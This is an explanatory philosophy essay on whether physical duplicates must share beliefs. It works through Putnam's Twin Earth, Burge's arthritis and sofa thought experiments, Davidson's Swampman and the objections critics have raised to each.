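# Physical duplicates, the arthritis case and Swampman: do identical internal states guarantee identical beliefs?

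## What belief content is, and what a physical duplicate is

Externalism about mental content is the view that two thinkers can be identical internally but have different beliefs, because what a belief is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or past. Internalism is the opposing view that thinkers who are identical internally must have the same beliefs. (Tyler Burge calls externalism anti-individualism; internalism is also called individualism.) The modern dispute began in the 1970s, when Hilary Putnam and then Burge described imaginary duplicates who seem to mean or believe different things. In 1987 Donald Davidson described a duplicate that, in his view, believes nothing at all. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 PhilPapers poll, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, 20% endorsed internalism and 29% gave some other answer, according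 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*.

### Attitudes and their contents

Suppose Smith believes that it is raining. Beliefs, hopes, fears and desires are attitudes, mental states that people report with a "that" clause. The words after "that" give the attitude's content, which is how the attitude represents the world as being. Content determines when a belief is true and when a desire is satisfied. Smith's belief is true if it is raining and false if it isn't.

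The kind of attitude and its content can vary separately. If Smith believes that it is raining, hoping that it is raining would be a different attitude with the same content, and believing that it is sunny would be the same attitude with a different content. Philosophers use content to decide whether two people have the same belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, the belief that grass is green and the belief that snow is white are different beliefs because their contents differ. Two people who both think snow is white share a belief in this sense, even if they formed it decades apart.

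Two beliefs can be about the same thing and still differ in content. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, gives the example "Al believes that many masts are made of aluminium". Aluminium is the thirteenth element in the periodic table, but replacing "aluminium" with that description may make a true report false, since Al may never have heard of the periodic table. The word "aluminium" in the "that" clause captures both which metal Al has in mind and how he thinks of it.

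Burge also describes a case in which content might seem to change but doesn't. Alfred looks at a sound apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had put a different apple there, identical in looks but rotten inside, Alfred's belief would have been false, with nothing inside Alfred any different. On Burge's reading, Alfred thinks the same thing in both situations and applies it to a different apple. So an externalist has to show that two duplicates' beliefs differ in content, not just that one is true and the other false.

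The debate also leaves knowledge aside because knowledge, unlike belief and desire, requires truth. Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, so duplicates in different weather can differ in what they know. Philosophers learn nothing about content from this difference, since it follows from the truth requirement alone.

### Internal duplicates

An internal duplicate of a system is another system that is exactly like it inside its boundary, though its surroundings and past may differ. For a human being, philosophers usually put the boundary at the skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates this with a penny, whose exact duplicate must have the same shape but need not be in anybody's pocket.

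Some properties seem internal to a thing but depend on something outside it. If a surgeon made a mark on someone's skin that matched a mosquito bite in every detail, it would not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito bit anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the position of every molecule of pigment. The copy has the same colours in the same places, but El Greco did not paint it. The dispute about duplicates is over whether believing that it is raining is like having a certain shape, which any physical duplicate would share, or like being a mosquito bite, which depends also on how the mark was made.

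The line between inner and outer is harder to draw than the penny example suggests. Katalin Farkas pointed out in 2003 that drawing it at the body excludes internalists who think the mind is not physical, including Descartes, the standard example of an internalist. Brie Gertler argued in 2012 that no way of drawing the line classifies the familiar positions correctly, so philosophers should drop the dispute. Putnam and Burge reduce the problem by stipulating thinkers who match in both body and conscious experience, so their cases do not depend on which of the two a philosopher counts as "inner".

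### The disputed thesis

With those terms in place, the internalist's claim has an exact form:

*For any x and y, in any possible situations, if x and y are internal duplicates, then x believes that p if and only if y believes that p.*

Here "p" stands for any content, and parallel claims cover hopes, desires and other attitudes. Philosophers call this kind of relation supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first set without differing in the second. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, gives the same claim for a single belief. According to the internalist, if one of two perfect duplicates believes that snow is white, the other must believe it too.

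The words "any possible situations" make the thesis very strong, because one possible pair of duplicates with different beliefs would refute it. The pair need not actually exist, which is why the literature contains so much science fiction. But a counterexample about one belief content doesn't show that other contents can differ between duplicates. If someone believes that something exists, for example, it is hard to imagine a duplicate who doesn't believe it too, and an externalist can accept that.

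The thesis also allows people who share a belief to differ internally, just as, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, two people might feel the same pain with different electrochemical activity in their brains. Internalists also accept that the world causes beliefs. Radiation can cause cancer, but cancer is still a condition of the body. Similarly, an internalist will say that rain caused Smith's belief, but that a duplicate of Smith in a desert would have the same belief.

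A simple example refutes the thesis as it stands. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne imagine that Juhani is hungry and believes that Juhani is hungry. Juhani's duplicate in a far-off land does not believe that *Juhani* is hungry. An internalist can answer this with a small change, restricting "p" to contents that single out no particular individual. Twin Earth is a more serious problem because the belief at issue there is general and concerns a kind of stuff.

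### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, was writing about words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, his target was a pair of assumptions: that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together, these assumptions imply that two speakers in the same psychological state cannot use a word with different extensions. Putnam's story is meant as a counterexample to this.

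Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for one liquid. The liquid that fills its oceans and falls as rain has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same in both places. After analysing the liquid, they would report home that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

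Putnam then sets the case in 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what these liquids were made of. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth who matches him in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Neither man, nor anyone he could ask, knows anything that would distinguish the two liquids. Even so, Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his twin's word applies to XYZ. If someone had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have been wrong, though no one could have shown this for about fifty years.

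Putnam argues that the word already excluded XYZ in 1750 because of how people introduce such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that speakers in the community mostly call "water". People have to investigate which samples are the same liquid, and this may take a long time. On this account, the chemists who worked out the composition of water discovered what the word had applied to all along. The exclusion of XYZ depends on the local stuff having a common nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if some of Earth's "water" had turned out to be H2O and some XYZ, the English word would have applied to both.

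Putnam applied his argument only to the meanings of words, and even allowed that the twins might have duplicate thoughts. Colin McGinn in 1977 and Burge in 1979 extended it to beliefs. In a belief report, the sentence after "that" expresses the content of the belief. Oscar's sentence "water quenches thirst" is true if and only if H2O quenches thirst, and his twin's is true if and only if XYZ does. The sentences differ in meaning, so the twins' beliefs differ in content and are therefore different beliefs. Oscar believes that water quenches thirst, while his twin, who has no beliefs about water, believes that *twater* quenches thirst. Philosophers coined "twater" because English has no ready word for what the twin's belief is about.

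Putnam thought that "water" had a hidden indexical element, meaning that it works partly like "here" or "this" and amounts to something like "the liquid around here". If so, perhaps the twins think the same thing and apply it to different liquids, as Alfred does with his apples, and the thesis survives. Burge replies in *Other Bodies* that "water" does not behave like an indexical. "Here" picks out a new place whenever the speaker moves, but "water", as English speakers use it, applies to H2O wherever they are. The word also appears inside the "that" clause, where it specifies how the thinker thinks of the liquid, and replacing it with another description of the same liquid could change the belief being reported. Burge judged that McGinn's earlier version had shown only that the twins' beliefs concern different things, which the apples already show. Burge seems right about the word, but his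 reply doesn't rule out that the twins *also* share some further, "narrow" content, as many philosophers who accept the case believe.

A well-known flaw in Twin Earth is that the human body is about 60% water, so a man on a planet without H2O cannot be a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Oscar. Putnam had other examples that avoid this problem. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. On a planet where the two words are switched, the word "elm" as used by a duplicate of Putnam would apply to beeches, and the two men could still be physically identical because neither tree is part of the human body. This example differs slightly from the original because botanists can tell elms from beeches. The difference between the speakers therefore depends partly on the experts around them, whereas in 1750 no expert on either planet could have told water from XYZ. Burge accepts this and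 attributes the difference in belief to the physical environment as mediated by the social one.

Other objections challenge the verdict itself. Eddy Zemach complained in 1976 that Putnam merely stipulates that pointing at a glass in 1750 picked out H2O. Peter Unger suggested in 1984 that XYZ might be a kind of water, depending on how one fills in the story. Burge replies that anyone who suggests this must make parallel claims about aluminium and helium, which he finds completely implausible. In Paul Boghossian's 1997 case of Dry Earth, duplicates of people on Earth share the illusion that a clear liquid runs from their taps. There is no liquid to fix what their word "water" applies to, and Boghossian argues that whatever externalists say about the content of these people's thoughts will be implausible. Daniel Korman and James Pryor have defended externalism against this argument. Zemach's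 complaint is the hardest to dismiss, because so much of the case depends on a judgement about how people used a word before they could have tested the liquid.

### Content and vehicle

The vehicle of an attitude is the physical or computational state that carries its content, such as a pattern of brain activity. Written words are a rough parallel, since the same letters, g-i-f-t, mean a present in English and poison in German. In a Twin Earth case free of the body-water flaw, the twins' brains are identical, so their vehicles match exactly, but externalists claim that the contents differ.

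Externalists can hold that beliefs are inside the body, though Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" has led some readers to think they put beliefs outside it. Davidson compared beliefs to sunburn, which is on the skin even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

Defenders of a separate thesis, the extended mind, hold that some vehicles lie partly outside the body. In their best-known example, Otto, who has early Alzheimer's disease, writes the address of a museum in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They count the sentence in the notebook as one of his beliefs. If they are right, a man identical to Otto inside the skin could have a different belief because he carried a different notebook, but then part of the vehicle would differ too. The two theses are logically independent, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers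 often accept one while denying the other.

Twin Earth changes the substances around the thinker, Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, changes how the community uses a word, and Davidson changes the thinker's past. Language Log's *Retraction Watch* reprints the passage in which Davidson presents the Swampman story as avoiding "some irrelevant difficulties" in Putnam's story. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes Davidson's verdict on the replica.

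| Case | What stays fixed | What varies | Verdict of the case's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Earth | Appearance, feelings and inner speech; the whole body too, once elms replace water | The stuff that the thinker's word applies to | The twins' words differ in meaning; McGinn and Burge extend the point to belief |
| Arthritis case | The patient's bodily history, behaviour, experiences and the word forms he hears and says | What other speakers apply "arthritis" to | Both patients have beliefs, with different contents |
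| Swampman | Physical make-up at the moment of replacement, and outward behaviour afterwards | The past: the replica has none | The replica has no thoughts |

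## Burge's arthritis case: the community's use of a word fixes what a speaker believes

### The three steps

Burge starts with a patient who is rational, generally competent in English and familiar with his own illness. The patient has ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom of it, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, which is false, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. When he tells his doctor about this fear, the doctor replies that nobody can have arthritis in the thigh and that he could have learned this from any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

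Burge then imagines a counterfactual situation in which the patient lives the same life in a different community. From birth until he first mentions his thigh to the doctor, he goes through the same physical events. He has the same diseases, makes the same movements, feels the same pains and hears the same sounds. In both lives he picked up the word "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody ever told him whether it applies to the thigh. But in the imagined community, doctors, lexicographers and informed lay people use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, so his usage is correct there rather than mistaken. The comparison ends when the patient voices his fear, because the two doctors will answer him differently.

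In the third step, Burge concludes that the counterfactual patient has few beliefs about arthritis and probably none. The patient doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, that he has had arthritis for years or that his father had it. The people around him don't use "arthritis" to mean arthritis, he has no other word for it, and Burge finds it hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. According to Sakai's *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity* (2022), Burge later coined the word "tharthritis" for the wider class of ailments. The counterfactual patient correctly believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh.

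Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. In the actual situation, the patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. Up to the moment when he voices his fear, the counterfactual patient is an internal duplicate of the actual one. Only the community's use of "arthritis" differs, along with whatever follows from that difference.
3. In the counterfactual community "arthritis" applies to ailments outside the joints, so it does not mean arthritis. The patient has no other word that means arthritis and no other way of having acquired the notion.
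4. A person in that position has no beliefs whose content includes the notion of arthritis.
5. So the counterfactual patient does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh.
6. So internal duplicates can differ in what they believe.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but premises 1 and 4 are judgements about how best to describe the two patients. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, points out that Burge does not present his thought experiments as deductive proofs. An internalist can consistently describe the counterfactual case differently, but would then have to reinterpret much of what people ordinarily say.

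### Why a difference in truth value is not enough

The actual patient's belief is false and the counterfactual patient's belief is true, but this doesn't show that the beliefs are different. The two situations are different possible worlds, and the same content can be true in one world and false in another. Smith's belief that it is raining is true today, but it would have been false, with the same content, if the day had been dry. Sakai gives the example "Arthritis afflicts more than one million people in the community". One patient might say this falsely and the other truly, and they could still be talking about the same disease.

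Burge argues instead from what the two words apply to. The ailment in the patient's thigh is physically the same in both situations, but the counterfactual community's word applies to it and the actual community's word does not. Nothing about the thigh can account for this, so the two communities must have different conditions for what counts as "arthritis". In the rain example, by contrast, the condition stays fixed while the weather changes. A belief's content, together with the facts, settles whether the belief is true, so beliefs expressed with the two words must differ in content.

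This establishes a difference between two public words, but it establishes a difference between the two patients only if each patient's belief has the content that his community's word expresses. That is easy to accept for the counterfactual patient, who uses the word as everyone around him does, but much less obvious for the actual patient, who uses it differently from his community.

### Incomplete understanding

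The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1, and on a general claim behind it: a person can have a belief while only incompletely understanding a notion that the belief involves. Burge called this possibility "the key to the thought experiment", in a passage that Sawyer quotes. (What Burge calls a notion, most later writers call a concept. It is the element of a content that a word like "arthritis" expresses.)

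As Sakai explains, the traditional picture is that a speaker attaches either the standard concept or a different one to a word. Burge adds the possibility that a speaker attaches the standard concept but partly misunderstands it. The patient and his doctor are then both thinking about arthritis, but the patient has a mistaken belief about it.

Burge accepts that some misunderstandings are too large for this and normally call for reinterpretation. In his example, a man says that he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast for the last few weeks, and the sensible conclusion is that he means orange juice. This follows the principle of charity, which says that an interpreter should prefer the reading that makes the speaker more rational or more often right. Burge does not rule out, however, that someone could literally believe an orangutan is a kind of fruit drink. His argument requires only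 that *some* misunderstandings do not force reinterpretation, and he thinks such cases are "legion". He suggests that anyone who doubts this should spend an hour or so with a dictionary. In a 2007 postscript he recalled that the idea had come partly from noticing how many words he used without fully understanding them.

Critics have complained that Burge never made the idea of incomplete understanding very clear. Abath, in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, tries to clarify it by analysing "Peter has the concept of arthritis" as a statement about whether Peter knows what arthritis is. People can know in part what something is, which fits the patient well. He knows that arthritis is painful and stiffens the joints, but not that it occurs only in joints.

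Burge's conclusion follows only if the patient is wrong about something that helps to make arthritis what it is. An ordinary factual mistake is not enough, as Burge acknowledged. Åsa Wikforss explained why in 2001, in a passage that Sakai quotes. If "arthritis afflicts the joints only" were simply a medical hypothesis, a community that rejected it might just have a different theory about the same disease, and there would be no reason to give its word a different meaning. The two patients would then share a belief that one community thought false and the other thought true.

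### Deference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that the patient has a belief about arthritis, although he is ready to apply the word to a thigh, because he lives among people who use it for a disease of the joints and would accept correction from the experts among them. This readiness to accept correction is called deference. Burge also describes it as a responsibility that speakers have assumed for "communal conventions governing language symbols" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

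The patient's reaction to the doctor's remark is the main evidence that he defers. He treats it as news about his illness and drops the belief. If he had meant some broader ailment all along, he could have said that the doctor had misunderstood him.

The two patients are equally ready to accept correction, because deference is a disposition and internal duplicates share their dispositions. Deference therefore cannot be what distinguishes them. It makes what each patient means by the word depend on how the people around him use it, and the two communities use it differently. No one has to actually correct the patient, which is why Burge can let him die before the doctor answers.

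How much deference a speaker needs is less clear. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* contrasts a speaker who readily defers to the expert and has a "dim but standard" understanding of the term with a stubborn speaker whose understanding is "clearly deviant". If this is right, a patient who would have argued with the doctor might have had a different belief from Burge's patient even before the doctor spoke. But the stubborn patient would not be an internal duplicate of Burge's patient, so an internalist could accept this difference.

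Not every speaker can defer to others about what a word means, since someone must be the expert. Wikforss, in *Semantic Externalism and Psychological Externalism* (2008), notes that on Burge's account the experts' practice determines the word's meaning, so his view conflicts with tradition only over what ordinary speakers need to know. She adds that social usage alone would not support Putnam's verdict that "water" already had different meanings on Earth and Twin Earth in 1750. Experts on both planets would have described what they called "water" in the same way at that time, so by this standard the word would have had the same meaning.

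### How far the argument extends

The argument also works for words outside medicine. Burge writes that he could have used an artefact term, a colour adjective, a word for a social role or a historical style, an abstract noun, or a verb of action or movement. His examples include "brisket", "contract" and "sofa". Sawyer describes a speaker who uses "sofa" for overstuffed armchairs as well as for sofas, and thinks it most plausible that this speaker has the ordinary concept of a sofa but understands it incompletely.

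Burge later extended externalism to a very large number of words for everyday things, including "mud", "bread" and "knife". Wikforss doubts that this works. Most people don't know how sofas are made, but that doesn't mean they only partly understand the word "sofa". To extend externalism to "sofa", Burge needs an example of someone who has the concept but doesn't know something essential to sofas, and Wikforss thinks convincing examples are hard to find.

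In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey (1993) argues for a different limit. He imagines Arthur, a doctor and researcher who has worked out the concept of arthritis himself, in a community with no word for it. Arthur believes that arthritis is painful, and his belief does not seem to depend on how anyone else talks. McKinsey concludes that Burge's case shows at most that a belief *sometimes* depends on the community, for instance when the believer inadequately understands one of its concepts.

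Burge tried to extend the argument to people who understand their words. He suggested running the thought experiment in reverse, starting with a patient who knows that arthritis affects only joints. In the counterfactual community the word has the wider use, so the same patient misunderstands it and accepts the doctor's correction that he has "arthritis" in his thigh. Burge says that in this case neither doctor nor patient would be using the notion of arthritis.

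McKinsey finds it absurd that other people's use of a word could deprive someone of a concept he fully understands. Suppose this person goes to bed early on the day the Society of Rheumatologists votes to apply "arthritis" to every rheumatoid ailment, while everyone else stays up and hears the news. He will surely still have the concept in the morning. The vote is not a close parallel, since Burge's counterfactual patient has lived with the wider usage from birth, and Burge agrees that the contents of a person's thoughts do not usually change as soon as the surroundings do. But McKinsey seems right about the reversed case itself. A man who firmly thinks of "arthritis" as inflammation of the joints can think about such inflammation in either community, as long as he has the concepts of a joint and of inflammation.

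So the case probably supports a narrower conclusion than Burge wanted. It still seriously threatens internalism, because a single pair of duplicates with different beliefs would refute that view. An internalist has to describe the original patient differently.

### Is the patient only wrong about a word?

One proposal is that the patient is mistaken about language. On this reading, he believes that people call the ailment in his thigh "arthritis", and the counterfactual patient believes the same thing. The belief is false in the first community and true in the second because the two communities use the word differently, so the case would not refute internalism.

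The patient surely does have some such belief about the word, but the proposal requires that he have it *instead of* a belief about the disease. Burge replies that we typically take what people say literally, even when they incompletely understand their words. The details of the case support him, since the patient is afraid of something in his leg and, when the doctor corrects him, wants to know what is wrong with the leg. If his false belief is really about a word, it is hard to see why his belief that arthritis is painful should not be about a word too, and the same would go for everyone who incompletely understands a term. Sawyer counts this kind of widespread reinterpretation as a drawback of resisting Burge.

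### One broader concept in both situations

Tim Crane proposed in 1991 that the patient has the concept of tharthritis in both situations and the concept of arthritis in neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that the patient's dispositions are the same in both situations, so nothing justifies giving him different concepts. Nicholas Georgalis took a similar view in 1999. Kent Bach had argued in 1987 that the patient's odd inferences are evidence that he is not using the notion of arthritis. If they are right, premise 1 is false, the patient's belief about his thigh is true even in the actual situation, and the doctor has misunderstood him.

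Burge helped this reading by allowing that a person who incompletely understands a content also has some other content that more or less captures his understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why, in that case, we should insist that he has the notion of arthritis as well. A good reason is that the patient and his doctor agree about so much. Both say that he has had arthritis for years, and by ordinary standards they believe the same thing. If his word expressed a broader concept, they would be using the same words to express different beliefs.

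*Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (2004) argues that Burge's own response to this objection fails, but that there is a better one: no alternative concept matches the patient's incorrect understanding. Retellings of the case give this some support. In Wikforss's version the wider word covers joints and ligaments, in the Internet Encyclopedia's it covers joints and muscles, and in McKinsey's it covers joints, tendons, muscles and bones. The patient's habits before he sees the doctor seem to fit all three. Anyone who credits him with one broader concept needs to say which concept it is, though Crane could perhaps answer that it is a vague one.

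### Two theories of one disease

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Wikforss alongside Crane, but Sawyer attributes a different argument to her. Wikforss allows that the actual patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis and proposes that the counterfactual patient has the same one. The counterfactual community might be our own in the future, after doctors have concluded that arthritis can affect the ligaments too. She draws on W. V. Quine's idea that people can give up what once looked like a definition without changing the meaning of the word. Premise 3 would then be false, since "arthritis" would mean arthritis in both communities.

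Sawyer replies that this confuses what the people in the story can know with what is true in the story. Burge stipulates that the dictionary is right that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, even if nobody in the patient's community could rule out that the dictionary is wrong. He is entitled to stipulate this in his own thought experiment, and cases like this surely happen sometimes.

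I think this reply, as far as it goes, succeeds.

Wikforss still has a second objection, which she pressed in 2008. She asks why, if charity requires us to reinterpret the man who says he drinks orangutans, it does not require us to reinterpret everyone who misuses a word. And if it seems wrong to reinterpret the arthritis patient, perhaps that is because his mistake was never conceptual.

Burge needs the patient's mistake to concern the concept of arthritis itself while still leaving the patient in possession of that concept. He never specified how much understanding is enough, and readers' judgements differ. Davidson, though an externalist himself, did not accept Burge's description of the patient. But the lack of a sharp boundary does not show that no mistake can meet both conditions. Sakai defends the possibility with the example of someone who does not think that birds fly. Such a person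 may know perfectly well which creatures "bird" applies to, but on Sakai's view still incompletely understands the concept of a bird. "Birds fly" is not analytic (true purely by definition), since penguins are birds. If Sakai is right, Burge can keep incomplete understanding without relying on the strict definitions that Quine attacked.

### Beliefs and belief reports

McKinsey has a different explanation of why premise 1 sounds true. He observes that Burge's argument seems to work for almost any word, and infers that it has more to do with "believes" than with "arthritis". A belief report can be *de dicto*, where the words after "that" capture how the believer thinks of something, or *de re*, where they only identify what the belief is about. McKinsey reads the report of the patient's belief as *de re*, meaning "As regards arthritis, he believes that he has it in his thigh." He says the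 report is false if read *de dicto*, because the patient does not hold the absurd belief that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh.

This also explains why the report sounds false in the counterfactual situation. The actual patient can think of arthritis as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'". In the counterfactual community the same description refers to tharthritis, so the patient there has no way of thinking about arthritis. The two patients could apply the same way of thinking to different diseases, much as Alfred applies one thought to different apples.

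To support this, McKinsey imagines that Arthur, the researcher, has a hypochondriac friend. After hearing about Arthur's work on a painful condition of the joints, the friend bets that he has the same condition in his thigh. It seems true to say that the friend believes he has arthritis in his thigh, yet their community has no word for arthritis that could have given him the concept. McKinsey's explanation covers this case, but it is not obvious that Burge's does.

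Burge had considered the *de re* reading and rejected it. According to McKinsey, Burge held that "arthritis" helps to specify the content of the belief, as "aluminium" does in the report about Al. He also held that the word captures the patient's own point of view, since the patient thinks of the condition in his thigh *that it is arthritis*. McKinsey answers that the first claim assumes what is in dispute, and that the second can also be read *de re*, as saying that the patient thinks, of the condition in his thigh and of arthritis, that the one is the other.

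Segal (2006), also an internalist, disagrees with McKinsey. In the draft paper *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, he finds the *de re* reading unnatural in the arthritis case. A person can point at a sofa and think "the same sort of thing as that", but pointing at a swollen joint would more likely pick out whatever disease is causing the swelling. McKinsey's fallback is that, if Burge is right about ordinary reports, an internalist can still talk about what someone believes "with complete understanding of the concepts involved", and duplicates will share beliefs of that kind. This may be a useful notion for psychology, but an internalist who falls back on it concedes that duplicates can differ in what they believe in the ordinary sense.

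Brian Loar made the related point in 1985 that the patient and the doctor may both count as believing that arthritis is painful, although the beliefs that make this true of each seem quite different. *Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée* (1992) follows Loar in concluding that the arthritis case affects everyday attributions of attitudes but has no bearing on contents as cognitive psychology classifies them.

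Segal develops Loar's argument by imagining that the patient goes to France and learns the word "arthrite" correctly, without realising that it translates "arthritis". The patient now sincerely says in English that he has arthritis in his thigh and denies in French that he has "arthrite" there. He is not being irrational, so he must have two concepts, even though the two public words mean the same. This is a strong argument against the view that everyone who competently uses a public word expresses exactly the same concept with it.

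Since the patient means arthritis by "arthrite" and so does not mean arthritis by "arthritis", Segal further argues that there is no longer a good reason to think his English word expresses a concept that applies to arthritis alone. There is then no compelling reason to distinguish his concept from his duplicate's. Segal admits that this part of the argument is less secure, and it has a gap. In a puzzle from Saul Kripke, which Segal discusses, a man has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman without realising that they are the same person. He has two concepts that apply to one man. The patient's two concepts could likewise both apply only to arthritis, which is all that Burge needs to distinguish him from his duplicate.

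### The sofa case and what unites the thought experiments

In 1986 Burge published a case that does not involve incomplete understanding. A man called A has learned the word "sofa" in the normal way and can recognise sofas reliably. He knows that people say sofas are for sitting on, but comes to suspect that this is a delusion or a cover story and that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts. He proposes reasonable tests of his theory. His duplicate, B, lives where the things that look like sofas *are* works of art or religious artefacts, and most would collapse if anyone sat on them. Burge calls these objects "safos", and B has true beliefs about them, whereas A has false beliefs about sofas.

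Sawyer uses this case to argue that Wikforss's objections do not address Burge's broader point. A understands the word and knows what the experts think. His error is largely empirical, but it does not follow that the two communities have different theories about the same things, because one community has sofas around it and the other has none. According to Sawyer, Burge's thought experiments share the principle that a concept's identity depends partly on the things it applies to, and not only on what the thinker believes about them. Incomplete understanding is one way to show this.

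Burge later gave a similar summary, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* sets out. A person can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. But in surroundings where a different kind of thing took its place and made the person's mistaken beliefs true, the person could not think about the original kind at all, unless there were some other way to acquire the concept.

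Segal challenges the sofa case by suggesting that we ask A whether a long upholstered seat, made only for sitting on, would be a sofa. If A says no, he probably does not mean *sofa* by "sofa", and the case's first step fails. If A says yes, it is easier to credit him with the ordinary concept and a strange theory of sofas.

Sawyer's principle also fits sofas and water better than arthritis. A and B have different objects around them, as do Oscar and his twin, but both of Burge's patients can live among people with exactly the same diseases. "Arthritis" applies to different ailments in the two communities only because speakers group the ailments differently. Burge wrote in 1986 that social practice often does not ultimately determine what people think, since the experts who agree on a definition may be wrong about the thing they are defining. But if "arthritis" simply means inflammation of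 the joints, the experts have little to be wrong about, and the difference between the two patients has to come from the usage itself.

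## Davidson's Swampman: a creature without a history has no thoughts

Burge's two patients have the same bodily history and differ only in the people around them. Davidson's Swampman case keeps the same people but removes the history. He presented it in Los Angeles on 28 March 1986 in "Knowing One's Own Mind", his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. The address appeared in print in 1987 and again in his *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

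Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp just as Davidson would have. He seems to recognise Davidson's friends and to return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

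Davidson acknowledged in a footnote that Stephen Stich had already used a very similar example in "Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis". Swampman's resemblance to Davidson is a coincidence, and this matters because a replica made by copying Davidson would have a readiness to say "house" at the sight of a house that traced back to houses Davidson had seen, while Swampman's traces back only to a tree and a bolt of lightning.

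### What Swampman cannot do

According to Davidson, Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met anybody. He can't remember Davidson's house or know the friends' names, though he seems to do both. He can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he didn't learn the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning. Davidson also says he doesn't see how Swampman can mean anything at all by his sounds, or have any thoughts.

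Some of these claims are much less controversial than others. Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, explains them with Roderick Chisholm's notion of a rooted property, which a thing can have at one time only if it also exists at some other time. Nobody can be divorced, or on a second holiday somewhere, in the first moment of their existence. Remembering one's father and recognising a friend are also rooted in the past. An internalist can accept this, for much the same reason that duplicates in different weather can differ in what they know. Someone who only seems to remember a wedding might have the same beliefs about it as someone who really remembers it.

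Leclerc puts knowing the meaning of a word on the same list, and cites Gilbert Ryle's remark that to know something, in one sense, is to have learned it and not forgotten it. Swampman doesn't know English in that sense, but this leaves open whether he could mean something by a word he never learned. Davidson therefore needs a separate argument that Swampman doesn't mean *house* by "house", and a stronger one that he has no thoughts, since he might still mean something else by the word.

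### How words come to be about things

Davidson's argument starts from the claim that causal interactions between people and parts of the world connect words to things. Suppose that seeing the moon, and nothing else, causes someone to hold a certain sentence true. The sentence probably means something like "There's the moon", and the thought it expresses is probably that the moon is there. The "probably" allows for understandable mistakes and second-hand reports. People can also learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson thinks that all language and thought must depend at some point on direct contact of this kind. In a passage that Leclerc quotes, Davidson says that words learned in the presence of the things they apply to "anchor language to the world".

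Davidson thinks externalism of this kind is necessary to explain how anyone can learn a language or find out what other people mean. He adds that the argument requires no science fiction and does not rest on intuitions about what we would say in imaginary situations. So rejecting the verdict on Swampman as incredible does not show what is wrong with the argument behind it. Applied to Swampman, the argument seems to be:

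1. A creature has thoughts and a language only if there have been causal interactions between it and some of the things that it thinks and talks about.
2. When Swampman comes into existence, there have been no such interactions.
3. So at that moment he has no thoughts and no language.

The moon example doesn't fully support the first premise. It makes a good case that when speakers have a history with the moon, this history helps to settle what their words are about. The premise adds that nothing else could settle it. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* questions this step. As *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* points out, having no causal history is different from having a history with the wrong things. Oscar's twin has spent his life calling XYZ "water", which is a reason not to interpret his word as applying to H2O. Swampman has no past usage that could conflict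 with interpreting his "water" as water. His dispositions all favour that interpretation, and nothing overrides them. (Jerry Fodor went further and held that dispositions settle the content of every thought except demonstrative ones, which pick something out as "this" or "that".)

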